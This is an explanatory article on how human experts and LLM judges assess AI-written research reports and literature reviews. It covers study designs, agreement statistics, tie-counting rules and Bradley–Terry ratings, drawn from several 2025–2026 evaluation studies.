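# Human assessment of AI-generated research reports and literature reviews

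## What AI research reports are and what their judges are asked

In human assessment of AI-generated research reports, people judge long, cited documents that an AI system has researched and written. The documents range from market analyses to reviews of the medical literature. They are produced by deep-research agents, which plan searches, read sources over many steps and write up the results, and can finish a report in minutes. The first products of this kind appeared in late 2024, and OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025.

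An evaluator is a person who judges a report. Evaluators may be deep experts who have worked on the exact question, near experts who work in the same broad field, or lay readers with no training in the subject. An LLM judge is a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, that scores or compares reports in place of a person.

### How a deep-research agent works

An agent is built around a language model with access to a search engine and other tools. In their survey *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the agent's work into four parts. The agent first breaks the question into smaller queries. It may write them all at once, write each based on the last result, or explore a tree of alternatives and abandon the weaker branches. It then retrieves and filters web pages and papers. Along the way, it stores interim findings and prunes them, because it gathers a lot of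 text over a long run. Finally, it writes the answer and attributes statements to sources.

The agent can repeat this cycle many times, basing each new search on what it has already read. A chatbot with ordinary web search usually fetches one batch of documents and answers from those. The agent therefore takes longer. In *Deep Research Agents*, Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) put its running time at roughly 5 to 30 minutes, compared with seconds to a few minutes for the chatbot. They also tested OpenAI's agent by requesting recent biomarkers that predict whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. The agent first returned a question about which cancers and which biomarkers they meant, then produced a referenced table in under eight minutes. They checked every citation against the original publication and found them all accurate, but they warn against expecting the same from other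 tasks or systems.

An AI-written review is a literature review or survey article that an AI system has drafted. A general report answers a question using whatever material is useful. For example, the requests in *DRACO* (2026), a test set that the search company Perplexity built from its users' queries, include financial analysis, law and shopping. A review, by contrast, must represent a body of research, so missing a relevant paper is a partial failure, though it may not matter in a market report. The reference list is therefore part of the result, and an evaluator can compare it with the one in a published review of the same topic.

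Both kinds of document are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), 640 research reports average about 10,000 tokens and 164 scientific surveys average nearly 29,000. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so the averages are very roughly 7,500 and 21,500 words. The answers in seven older test sets for LLM judges average between 94 and 446 tokens. An evaluator can hold an answer that short in mind all at once, but nobody can do that with a 29,000-token survey.

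In late 2026 the better agents do most of what a question explicitly asks. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine agents on 40 tasks. ChatGPT Deep Research, running GPT-6, came first with 83.08 out of 100. LongCat-DeepResearch came second with 82.62; it is made by Meituan, where several of the benchmark's authors work. Claude Research scored 66.93 and Gemini Deep Research 51.22. Agents do less well on completeness. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked 16 agents against lists of related facts drawn from Wikipedia, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 57.04%. However, the agents never saw the lists, and a good report could reasonably leave out some of the items. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI, which include more than report writing. In October the leaders, Claude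 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those models' successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Choosing a system and relying on a report

An evaluator may be helping to determine which system writes better reports in general, or deciding whether to rely on one particular report. The two decisions need different evidence. Over many reports, an evaluator's mistakes partly cancel out, provided they are not all in the same direction. Someone judging a single report can't rely on this averaging, and even the system that is best on average can still write a bad report on their question.

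Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured how closely one LLM judge agreed with experts. They had experts rank reports from six systems on 200 computer science questions, and compared the rankings with the judge's scores. The rank correlation was 0.40 for system averages and 0.25 for individual reports, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there were no ties, 0.40 would mean that the judge and the experts put 70% of pairs in the same order, and 0.25 would mean about 62%. The 0.40 figure is based on only six systems, however, and leaving out one of them, Elicit, raised it to 0.70.

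Ratings that compare systems are also used to train report-writing systems and to test LLM judges. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree picked the better of two reports on the same query. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their choices then guided the training of report-writing systems. To test LLM judges, Chen and colleagues compared 32 combinations of model and instructions with expert judgments on long documents. The best combination matched the experts 67% of the time on average, while guessing between two reports would give 50%. Flaws in the human ratings affect both uses. If evaluators are too easily pleased by tidy formatting, a model trained using their choices will learn to format tidily, and an LLM judge with the same weakness will look accurate.

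### Forms of judgment

In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator reads two reports on the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Wu and colleagues collected human preferences this way on 80 pairs, hiding which system had written each report. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to award gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time, which yields three pairs per question. Evaluators don't have to agree on a rating scale, but the report they prefer may still be inadequate.

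An overall score is one number for each report. It can show that two reports are both poor but not why, and two evaluators who both give a 6 may have quite different complaints.

A criterion rating is a separate judgment on one named quality, such as coverage or claim support. This can become very detailed. *DRACO* has an average of 39.3 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy and the rest on breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Human experts drafted the criteria with help from a language model, and an LLM judge marks each one as met or unmet. The criteria carry weights, some of them negative: a correct fact earns at most 20 points, while dangerous medical advice can cost 500. (Perplexity's own agent came first.)

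For a claim-by-claim check, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to label each sentence as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was. To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid claims whose correct label they already knew among the others. These made up a quarter of all items, and experts working unaided labelled 60.8% of them correctly.

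Five measures summarise such judgments:

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The share of judgments on which two evaluators, or an evaluator and an LLM judge, give the same answer | The same choice on 70 of 100 pairs: 70% |
| Rank correlation | How closely two rankings match, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | Four systems form six pairs; two rankings order five alike and one oppositely: (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 |
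| Citation precision | The share of a report's citations that support the claims they accompany | 34 of 40 citations: 85% |
| Citation recall | The share of a report's claims that their citations fully support | 30 of 50 claims: 60% |
| Coverage | The share of the points or papers a good answer needs that the report contains | 12 of 20 points: 60% |

Agreement rates depend heavily on how a study counts ties. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts agreed with one another 55.0% of the time when cases where one expert called a tie and another made a clear choice counted as disagreement. Giving those cases half credit raised the rate to 82.9%.

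The rank correlation in the table is Kendall's τ. A common variant, τ_b, allows for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

Here C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in only the first or only the second ranking. Spearman's ρ, the other usual choice, is the correlation between the rank positions. It is 0.80 for the four systems in the table, so the same disagreement can look milder or worse depending on the statistic.

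Citation precision and citation recall can also differ widely. A report with twenty claims and only one citation, a sound one, has 100% citation precision but 5% citation recall. Researchers also define these measures slightly differently. Hwang and colleagues, for example, count partial support towards precision but require full support for recall.

Coverage is the only one of the five that needs a list of what the report should have contained. Huang and colleagues generated this list automatically for *DRBench Pro*, with about 306 items per question. They score breadth (how many lines of inquiry a report takes up) separately from depth (how far it follows each one), then take the square root of the product. A report with 90% breadth and 40% depth scores 60%, whereas a plain average would give 65%, so neglecting either one lowers the score more.

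### Why the task is hard

Open questions have no single right answer. Wu and colleagues describe two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One estimates total demand under several scenarios and tests how much the forecast depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups, such as active retirees and those who live alone, and looks for business opportunities in each. Both answer the question, but which is better depends on who is asking, and an investor and a home-care company could reasonably disagree.

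A report may contain hundreds of claims, and Huang and colleagues report in *DeepFact* that verifying a single claim can take hours, so evaluators check only a sample. The *DeepFact* experts labelled 40 claims per report, chosen for importance and risk, while Hwang and colleagues asked their experts to pick five to eight central claims. Either way, most of a long report goes unchecked, and a different sample might have led to a different verdict.

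The evidence for those claims lies outside the text, so an evaluator has to open a cited source to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Wong and colleagues note that the subtler citation errors in medical reviews, such as a misread result or a finding taken out of context, are hard to detect unless an expert checks the original sources. Even a claim that its source supports may be false, because the source may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked the one study that fits. To judge whether a claim is true, an evaluator has to look beyond the reference list, which is much more work than checking support.

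Omissions are harder still to detect, because every sentence of a review can be accurate and well cited while the most important study in the field is missing. Huang and colleagues point out in *DRBench Pro* that a factuality check can catch an unsupported statement but cannot penalise absent knowledge. The evaluator has to know, or find out independently, what the review should include.

Length can hide how little a report says about the user's actual problem. Chen and colleagues describe a user who wanted to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction, which was the whole difficulty. The response, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the program's syntax, other software and general background, but included only a few sentences on direction. The human score was 5.87, while the LLM judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it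 9.26. This is a clear case of overrating, which means rating a report higher than its measured accuracy, support or coverage warrants.

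## Choosing the judges and the question to put to them

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI varied both the judges and the question put to them in a study published in March 2026. They were checking ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores reports on computer science questions. Each report is scored on relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), coverage, citation precision and citation recall, and the overall score is the average of the four. If the benchmark works, its scores should match experts' opinions of the same reports, which the researchers tried to find out in three ways.

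### Three settings

Five people served as the experts. Four hold doctorates and one a master's degree; four work in computer science and one in mathematics.

In the first setting, the researchers assigned 200 questions to experts at random, regardless of speciality. For each question, two experts each ranked three reports by personal preference, awarding medals, with ties allowed. This gave 600 pairs of reports to compare.

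The second setting used near experts and criterion ratings. The four computer scientists sorted the unused test questions into those within, near and outside their expertise, and each took five from the first two groups. For every report, they ticked irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale and checked central claims against the cited evidence. They awarded the medals only after doing this. The medals produced 60 pairs from 20 questions.

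In the third setting, five deep experts each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally one from their own research, then rated and ranked the reports as in the second setting. This produced 75 pairs from 25 questions.

### How ties change the agreement rate

In the first setting, two experts gave the same answer on 55.0% of pairs. Each expert had three possible answers (one report, the other, or a tie), so two people guessing would usually agree on fewer than half the pairs. A small example shows how much the rule for counting ties can change the agreement rate.

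Suppose two experts compare the same 20 pairs. They pick the same winner on 9 and both call a tie on 2. On another 6, one calls a tie while the other picks a winner. On the last 3 they pick opposite winners.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie against a preference is a disagreement | (9 + 2)/20 | 55% |
| A tie against a preference earns half credit | (9 + 2 + 3)/20 | 70% |
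| A tie against a preference earns full credit | (9 + 2 + 6)/20 | 85% |
| Every pair with a tie drops out | 9/12 | 75% |
| No ties allowed, so an undecided expert picks at random | (9 + 1 + 3)/20 | 65% on average |

The experts hold the same opinions in every row, yet the rate runs from 55% to 85%.

A fairer comparison allows for the agreement that guessing would produce. If each expert calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either report equally often, two guessers agree at a rate of

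t² + (1 − t)²/2

In the example, 10 of the 40 answers are ties, so t is 0.25 and guessing gives 34.4%. Without ties it gives 50%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over guessing the evaluators achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first row of the table, κ is (0.55 − 0.344)/(1 − 0.344) = 0.31. For the last row, it is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30. The raw agreement rates differ by ten points, but agreement corrected for chance is almost the same.

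Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement under half credit, but half credit can't raise 55.0% that far. Even if one expert had called a tie on all of the remaining 45.0% of pairs, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The higher figure must come from a more lenient rule than the one they describe. Full credit would produce it if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner on 27.9% of pairs, and the two picked opposite winners on 17.1%. In that case, the experts disagreed more often about whether a difference was large enough to matter than about which of the pair was better.

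An LLM judge's numerical scores rarely tie exactly, so the researchers counted close scores as ties, setting the threshold so that the judge tied about as often as the experts. The judge then agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, not far below the experts' agreement with each other. But it matched only 62.4% of the verdicts on which both experts agreed, so inconsistency among the experts explains only part of its disagreement with them. Other models used as the judge, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, agreed with the experts on between 51.5% and 57.1% of pairs. All of these models have since been surpassed.

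The benchmark was better at ranking systems (correlation 0.40) than single reports (0.25). These correlations rise to 0.60 and 0.36 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Elicit accounts for much of the mismatch, because the LLM judge placed it second of six systems and the experts placed it fifth. The researchers had put all the reports into a single format so that style wouldn't favour any system, and they suspect that this spoiled Elicit's intended presentation. Reformatting reports to hide which system wrote them carries the same risk.

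### What an overall preference leaves out

An expert who prefers one report has weighed several qualities to reach a single answer, so two experts can rate every quality the same and still prefer different reports. Suppose both rate report A 5 for coverage and 2 for citations, and report B 3 for coverage and 5 for citations. If the first expert gives coverage 80% of the weight and citations the rest, A wins by 4.4 to 3.4. If the second gives coverage 30%, B wins by 4.4 to 2.9.

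This makes overall preferences a poor test of an LLM judge's scores on any one criterion. If the judge's citation scores don't match experts' preferences, the judge may be bad at checking citations, or the experts may have cared more about something else. Asking the experts to rate the citations separately distinguishes these explanations. The table shows how often the LLM judge's scores in Hwang and colleagues' study matched the experts' overall preferences, and how often they matched the same experts' ratings on the same criterion.

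| LLM judge's score | Near experts: overall preference | Near experts: same criterion | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

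The difference is largest for coverage, where the LLM judge's scores have a rank correlation of 0.49 with near experts' own coverage ratings but 0.00 with their preferences. Comparing the scores only with preferences would make them look useless. The average of the four scores matches preferences better than any single score, presumably because experts also weigh several qualities.

Citation precision hardly changed, and the team suspected that the experts and the LLM judge had been checking different claims. So they gave 15 researchers in AI and language processing 80 claims that the judge had also checked. The researchers and the judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a given citation supported it. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases. Leaving out Elicit, whose claims the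 researchers often found confusing, raised the two rates to 75% and 81%. Agreement may be higher than in the earlier figures partly because two raters are more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no question about one claim than on a three-way comparison of two reports. Even so, instructions for rating a criterion clearly need to specify which claims to check as well as what to check them for.

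A coverage rating also needs a list of points to look for. Hwang and colleagues had a language model collect candidate points from several reports and merge them into one pooled list. They asked the five experts to rank this list against two others, one written by people for an earlier benchmark and one a language model produced from its own knowledge. The pooled list won 70% of its 50 comparisons, the model's list 40% and the human list 28%. The experts had just read reports on the same questions, so the pooled list may have done well partly because its points seemed familiar. A list built this way also can't include a point that appears in none of the reports.

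Experts differ in what they value. When the researchers compared each expert's medals with that expert's own criterion ratings, one expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. Organisation, flow, background and informativeness also mattered, more to some experts than to others. Each expert's weights are rough because they come from at most ten questions. But the variation is wide enough that two panels of five could choose different winners, even if both read with equal care.

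Changing the question can also change which system ranks first. In *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, 17 students and industry researchers compared reports from three agents on 176 queries. They could also vote up or down on the steps each agent displayed as it worked. GPT Researcher ranked first on the finished reports but last on the steps, with 74.7% approval compared with more than 90% for the other two. The study attributes the low approval to GPT Researcher's brief, abstract progress messages. A user who wants to follow an agent's work might therefore choose a different system from one who only reads the report.

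### Near experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge agrees more closely with near experts than with deep experts. The judge's overall score matched near experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs, or 39 pairs, and deep experts' preferences on 57.3% of 75, or 43 pairs. The gap is 7.7 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if the study were repeated, is

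√(0.650 × 0.350/60 + 0.573 × 0.427/75) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 points, which is larger than the gap itself. A 95% confidence interval runs from deep experts agreeing more with the judge by about 9 points to near experts agreeing more by about 24. Even that is too narrow, because it treats all the pairs as independent, when each set of three comes from one person's ranking of three reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, a study would need about 630 independent pairs in each setting.

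The results on individual criteria are inconclusive. Agreement on relevance was 11 points higher with deep experts, while agreement on citation recall was 10 points lower, but neither difference reaches one and a half standard errors. The researchers suggest that deep experts expect more support for a claim because they know the literature better. This is plausible, but the differences are too uncertain to confirm it.

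The two settings differed in more than expertise. The deep experts worked on new questions, and the mathematician joined the four computer scientists. FutureHouse's Falcon replaced Elicit, which the researchers could no longer access. Elicit had caused much of the earlier disagreement, so its absence should, if anything, have raised agreement in the deep setting. Deep experts also know what they meant by the questions they wrote, so they may reject a report for misreading a question where another specialist would have found the reading reasonable. The study can't separate this effect from that of deeper knowledge of the subject. Only one expert judged each question in these two settings, so the results can't show whether deep experts agree with one another more than near experts do.

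A follow-up provides somewhat better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers chose the ten questions in each setting on which expert and judge disagreed most. They showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance the two had disagreed about, along with the judge's reasoning where available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. In both settings they kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The difference between the settings was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 passages as independent even though they came from 20 reports and at most five people.

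This result shows how experts respond to a challenge. Nobody established which answers were correct, so a near expert who switched may have learned something or may have given way to a confident explanation. It is therefore better to record an evaluator's judgment before showing them a model's, particularly when the evaluator is a near expert. Experts kept a low share of their original answers, so many of those labels were evidently not firm opinions, and relevance ratings should be treated with caution.

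### Why agreement rates from different studies can't be compared

Other studies report much higher agreement. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two experts in the report's subject scored each of 45 reports, three on each of 15 tasks, from 1 to 5. They put pairs of reports in the same order 79% of the time. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested reports that combine text with charts and images, written by eight systems on 100 tasks. Three of the 20 annotators, all with master's degrees, judged each report, and they agreed with one another on 74.2% of pairs. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang and colleagues), three PhD-level annotators scored each of 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality.

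| Study | Form of judgment | Systems | Agreement between evaluators | LLM-based scores against evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Medals for three reports, ties allowed | 6 | 55.0% of pairs | 51.6% of pairs |
| Han and colleagues | Overall score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 79% of pairs | 84% of pairs |
| Ma and colleagues | Scores, converted into preferences | 8 | 74.2% of pairs | 78.4% of pairs |
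| *Deep Research Comparator* | Choice between two reports, no ties | 3 | 50–100% with the majority | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 10, averaged over three people | 6 | – | Kendall's τ of 0.70–0.75 |

The most important difference behind the results in this table is how far apart the systems are in quality. The table does not show that the Allen Institute's experts were careless or its LLM judge unusually weak. Hwang and colleagues showed the effect of this quality gap in their own data by comparing two systems at a time, with the same experts, judge and rule for ties. The experts agreed with each other on 55.3% of pairs for two close systems, ScholarQA-CS2's own agent and a variant of it, and on 73.1% for the same agent and Perplexity, which came last. The LLM judge's agreement with the experts rose from 43.4% to 83.7%.

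The number of systems matters mainly because it changes the mix of easy and hard comparisons. A study of one good, one middling and one poor system contains mostly easy comparisons. Hwang and colleagues found 64.1% agreement between experts for three such systems, compared with 57.0% for their three best. Adding systems of similar quality makes more of the comparisons hard. In *TVIR*, the eight systems' overall scores ranged from 52.5 to 74.4 out of 100, so many pairs were probably easy to separate.

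Similar quality between systems doesn't fully explain low agreement among voters, though. *Deep Research Comparator* attributes its low agreement to the small number of queries and the similar quality of its three agents. On the four queries used to measure agreement, voters mostly preferred GPT Researcher to Perplexity, by majorities of 75% to 100%, although an LLM judge had scored the two almost equally. Voters split evenly or nearly evenly between GPT Researcher and the study's own baseline agent, which the LLM judge had scored 11 points lower for insight. If the LLM judge's scores are a fair guide to quality, voters agreed most where the systems were closest, but four queries are too few to explain why.

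That study also measured a different quantity, the consensus rate, which is the share of voters who sided with the majority and can't fall below 50%. If five people split four to one, the consensus rate is 80%, but only 6 of the 10 possible pairs of voters agree, so the agreement rate is 60%. Voters also had no tie button, so anyone who saw no difference still had to choose. In *DEER* and *TVIR*, a tie occurs only when two scores are exactly equal. Medals make ties easier to give, which lowers the agreement rate under the strict rule for counting ties.

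Averaging raises agreement in another way. One person's score includes that person's quirks, and these partly cancel in an average. If two evaluators' scores correlate at r, the averages of two similar panels of k evaluators should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.5, this gives 0.67 for panels of two and 0.75 for panels of three. An LLM judge that tracks the evaluators' shared opinion will therefore match their average better than it matches any one of them. Han and colleagues compared their LLM judges with the mean of two experts, but compared the experts with each other one to one. The judges' 84% (an average over five models) is therefore not strictly comparable with the experts' 79% and doesn't show that the judges were better than an expert. The judges' linear correlation was lower than the experts', at 0.73 against 0.81. The experts' 79% also comes from only 45 pairs,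 so its standard error is about 6 points.

Huang and colleagues likewise compared their benchmark with the mean of three experts' ratings. If there were no ties, correlations of 0.70 to 0.75 would mean that the benchmark and the mean rating put about 85% to 88% of pairs in the same order. Because the ratings were averaged, this figure can't be compared with how often the experts agreed with each other.

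The same researchers report high agreement on a much narrower question. Ten annotators marked whether 12 reports contained particular facts from the benchmark's lists, and two annotators independently made each of the 3,695 judgments. Their kappa was 0.84 before a third person settled the differences. Checking whether a report mentions a stated relationship between two things leaves little room for taste. But agreement about whether the facts are present doesn't show that a good report needs them.

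*TVIR* shows that averaging over questions can hide frequent disagreement between an LLM judge and people. The judge disagreed with people on more than a fifth of report pairs, yet its average scores for the eight systems correlated with people's average scores at 0.997.

### Matching the judges and the question to the purpose

Asking for an overall preference is a reasonable way to find out which system people would rather use. The evaluators should resemble the intended readers, because experts with different priorities will favour different systems. The closer the systems are, the more comparisons the study needs. If readers prefer one system 70% of the time, about 47 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference, but if they prefer it 55% of the time, about 780 are needed for the same chance. It is worth having at least two people judge some of the same pairs,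 recording ties separately, and reporting the preference rate under more than one rule for counting ties.

A preference is little help in deciding whether to rely on a particular report, since the better of two reports may still be wrong or incomplete. For that decision, the evaluator should rate the report on flaws that would make it unusable, such as unsupported claims or a missing body of work. Near experts can check whether a source supports a sentence if the source is readable to someone in the field. Deep experts are most useful for judging whether the report leaves out something important, which takes closer knowledge of the question. This advice is based on what the task requires, because Hwang and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers and couldn't test whether their deep experts were more accurate.

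To test an LLM judge, they recommend asking people the same question that the judge answers, criterion by criterion. The citation follow-up suggests also giving people and the judge the same claims. They favour near experts if the judge is to stand in for general users, and deep experts who write their own questions if it must assess details that only a specialist would understand. This recommendation is sensible, although the 7.7-point gap doesn't support it. A test should compare the judge with individual evaluators as well as with their average, so that the human and machine figures refer to the same thing.

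Specialists can contribute without rating every report. In *DEER*, a specialist wrote notes for each task on what a good report should contain, and a second specialist reviewed them. For a task on value iteration, a method for computing the best sequence of decisions, the report had to explain that the method's guarantee depends on rewards being bounded, whether they are positive or negative. Han and colleagues then measured how closely LLM judges matched the experts' scores with different kinds of help. Judges that scored overall quality agreed with the experts on 68% of pairs, and scoring broad dimensions separately raised this to 77%. Breaking the dimensions into 101 detailed but general items left agreement at 76%. Adding the specialists' notes raised it to 84%, and each task's notes can be reused for every report on that task.

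## Comparing AI-written reviews with reviews written by people

To test whether AI systems write reviews as well as people do, researchers ask experts to compare an AI-written review with a human one on the same topic. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 such judgments, and the experts preferred the human drafts by a wide margin. Smaller studies have found narrower gaps, and an early one found that experts often preferred the AI's text. The results depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison and which human text they choose.

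### Setting up the comparison

Evaluators need to know the topic, because someone outside the field can judge the prose but not whether the review describes the field correctly. Zhao and colleagues tagged each topic by field and subfield, asked candidate evaluators about their research areas and publications, and gave each comparison to people who worked in the area. However, this matching also selects the people most likely to recognise a published review or to care how it treats their own work.

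Hiding authorship keeps evaluators from marking a text up or down because a machine wrote it, but removing names may not be enough, because the writing can reveal the author. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 15 published urology studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract for every study, and eight urologists guessed whether a human or an AI had written each of the 60 abstracts, including the originals. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, they called 62.4% of the human abstracts human, but also 50.7% of the AI ones. For Claude's abstracts the figure was 60.0%, almost the same as for the human abstracts. Confident reviewers were right no more often than hesitant ones, and the reviewers agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Blinding therefore worked fairly well for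 these abstracts, but a full review gives an evaluator many more clues.

A common format removes some of those clues. Hack and colleagues changed only the section headings of the human abstracts. They had asked the models for 230–250 words, but 35 of the 45 AI abstracts were longer, so length remained a possible clue. Standardising length and style as well would be stricter, but evaluators are judging these too, and an editor can change a review's quality by trimming rambling text or removing a useful table. Hwang and colleagues suspected that their common format had made Elicit's layout worse. Researchers can check for this by showing some evaluators the original layout and seeing whether the result changes.

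Randomising the reading order prevents the same side from always having the advantage of being read first. Zhao and colleagues randomised which draft appeared on the left. Hack and colleagues shuffled their 60 abstracts once and gave all eight reviewers the same sequence, so any tiredness would have affected the same abstracts each time. A different order for each reviewer would have spread that effect across the abstracts.

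Finally, evaluators need to be able to answer that two drafts are equally good or that neither is acceptable. Otherwise, they have to pick one even when they prefer neither. But the reported win rate can leave these answers out. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, experts prefer the AI draft in 20 and the human draft in 60, call 5 ties, and judge both drafts bad in 15. The AI draft wins 25% of the 80 comparisons with a winner, but that percentage excludes the 15 cases in which the expert would have used neither draft.

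### The LitReview Arena results

Zhao and colleagues took their topics from more than 3,000 survey papers on AI, published between 2022 and 2025 and each cited more than 50 times. A language model reduced each survey to a short topic, and the researchers asked nine AI systems to conduct a literature review on it. All 105 evaluators had experience writing AI papers. They could follow citations and search for other work, and they explained their choices in writing. The researchers told them not to reward fluent prose, long reference lists or generic suggestions for future work.

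For each pair of drafts, the evaluators answered five questions:

- Coverage: which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers?
- Claim support: which backs its key claims more reliably with relevant citations?
- Structure: which organises earlier work into categories or comparisons that clarify how approaches relate?
- Research suggestions: which identifies more important and less obvious gaps or future directions?
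- Overall utility: which would a researcher prefer as a starting point?

AI drafts won 208 (23.0%) of 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts on overall utility. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 20% to 26%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same people and topics appear in multiple comparisons. The figure pools all nine AI systems, the best of which was GPT-5.2. Newer models have since surpassed all of them.

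### How Bradley–Terry ratings work

A pooled win rate doesn't show how good each system is, and separate win rates can mislead if some systems faced stronger opponents. Bradley–Terry ratings allow for the opposition. The method gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. If A beats B three times out of four, A is three times as strong as B. If B also beats C three times out of four, A should beat C nine times out of ten, because multiplying the two odds of 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1. The method can predict this even if nobody has compared A with C. But it assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. Experts would break that assumption if they preferred A to B for its structure, B to C for its coverage and C to A for its suggestions.

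Researchers usually convert strengths into ratings on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On overall utility, the human drafts are rated 1,668.8 and GPT-5.2 is rated 1,449.1, a gap of 219.7. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 0.549, and 10 to that power is 3.54. GPT-5.2's chance of beating a human draft is therefore 1/(1 + 3.54), or 22%. The table repeats the calculation for each criterion and also shows how often experts agreed with one another.

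| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Gap | GPT-5.2's implied chance of winning | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1,787.4 | 1,632.8 | 154.6 | 29% | 83.3% |
| Claim support | 1,565.6 | 1,536.5 | 29.1 | 46% | 55.6% |
| Structure | 1,502.5 | 1,322.4 | 180.1 | 26% | 63.9% |
| Research suggestions | 1,521.5 | 1,272.7 | 248.8 | 19% | 55.6% |
| Overall utility | 1,668.8 | 1,449.1 | 219.7 | 22% | 86.1% |

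(Because a tie counts as half a win for each side, the "chance" is strictly an expected score.)

These percentages are rough, and the pooled count of 208 wins in 904 (23.0%) is more reliable. The ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would beat a human draft 22% of the time, every other system less than 10%, and an even mix of all nine about 5%. The actual pooled rate was higher than all of these, so either the ratings exaggerate the gaps or they don't use the usual 400-point scale.

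Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Zhao and colleagues report that agents outperform plain language models by over 60%, a figure that appears to come from the ratio of their average ratings, 1,182 to 721. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce that lead to 27% without changing any of the predictions.

### What the experts agreed on

The near draw on claim support might mean that GPT-5.2 supported its claims almost as well as people do. It might also mean that the experts couldn't tell which drafts were better supported, since they agreed with one another on only 55.6% of these judgments. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the cited sources the evaluators opened. Still, the votes weren't entirely random, because Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored 459 points below the human drafts on the same criterion.

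Experts agreed on overall utility (which draft they would rather start from) 86.1% of the time, much more often than they agreed on which draft's claims had better support. All five agreement rates are exact multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from about 36 pairs of judgments. If so, the standard errors are about 6 percentage points for overall utility and 8 for claim support. The difference between the two rates is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

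Zhao and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that usefulness depends more on structure and research suggestions than on coverage. Across the ten sets of drafts, the rank correlation with overall utility is 0.99 for structure, 0.96 for research suggestions and 0.90 for coverage. Their published ratings also give 0.96 for claim support, which they don't mention. The lower figure for coverage is mostly due to three systems within 24 points of one another, whose order could easily have been different. The same person also answered all five questions about a pair, so someone who liked one draft may have rated it higher on everything.

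Structure may not be a general weakness of AI reviews. Zhao and colleagues tested two systems built for research and review writing, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, on a subset of the topics. Open Deep Research trailed the human drafts by only 12 points on structure, which implies a 48% chance of winning, and by 80 points on overall utility, which implies a 39% chance. In a pilot study in biology, however, the average agent trailed the human drafts by 536 points on structure and 674 on overall utility.

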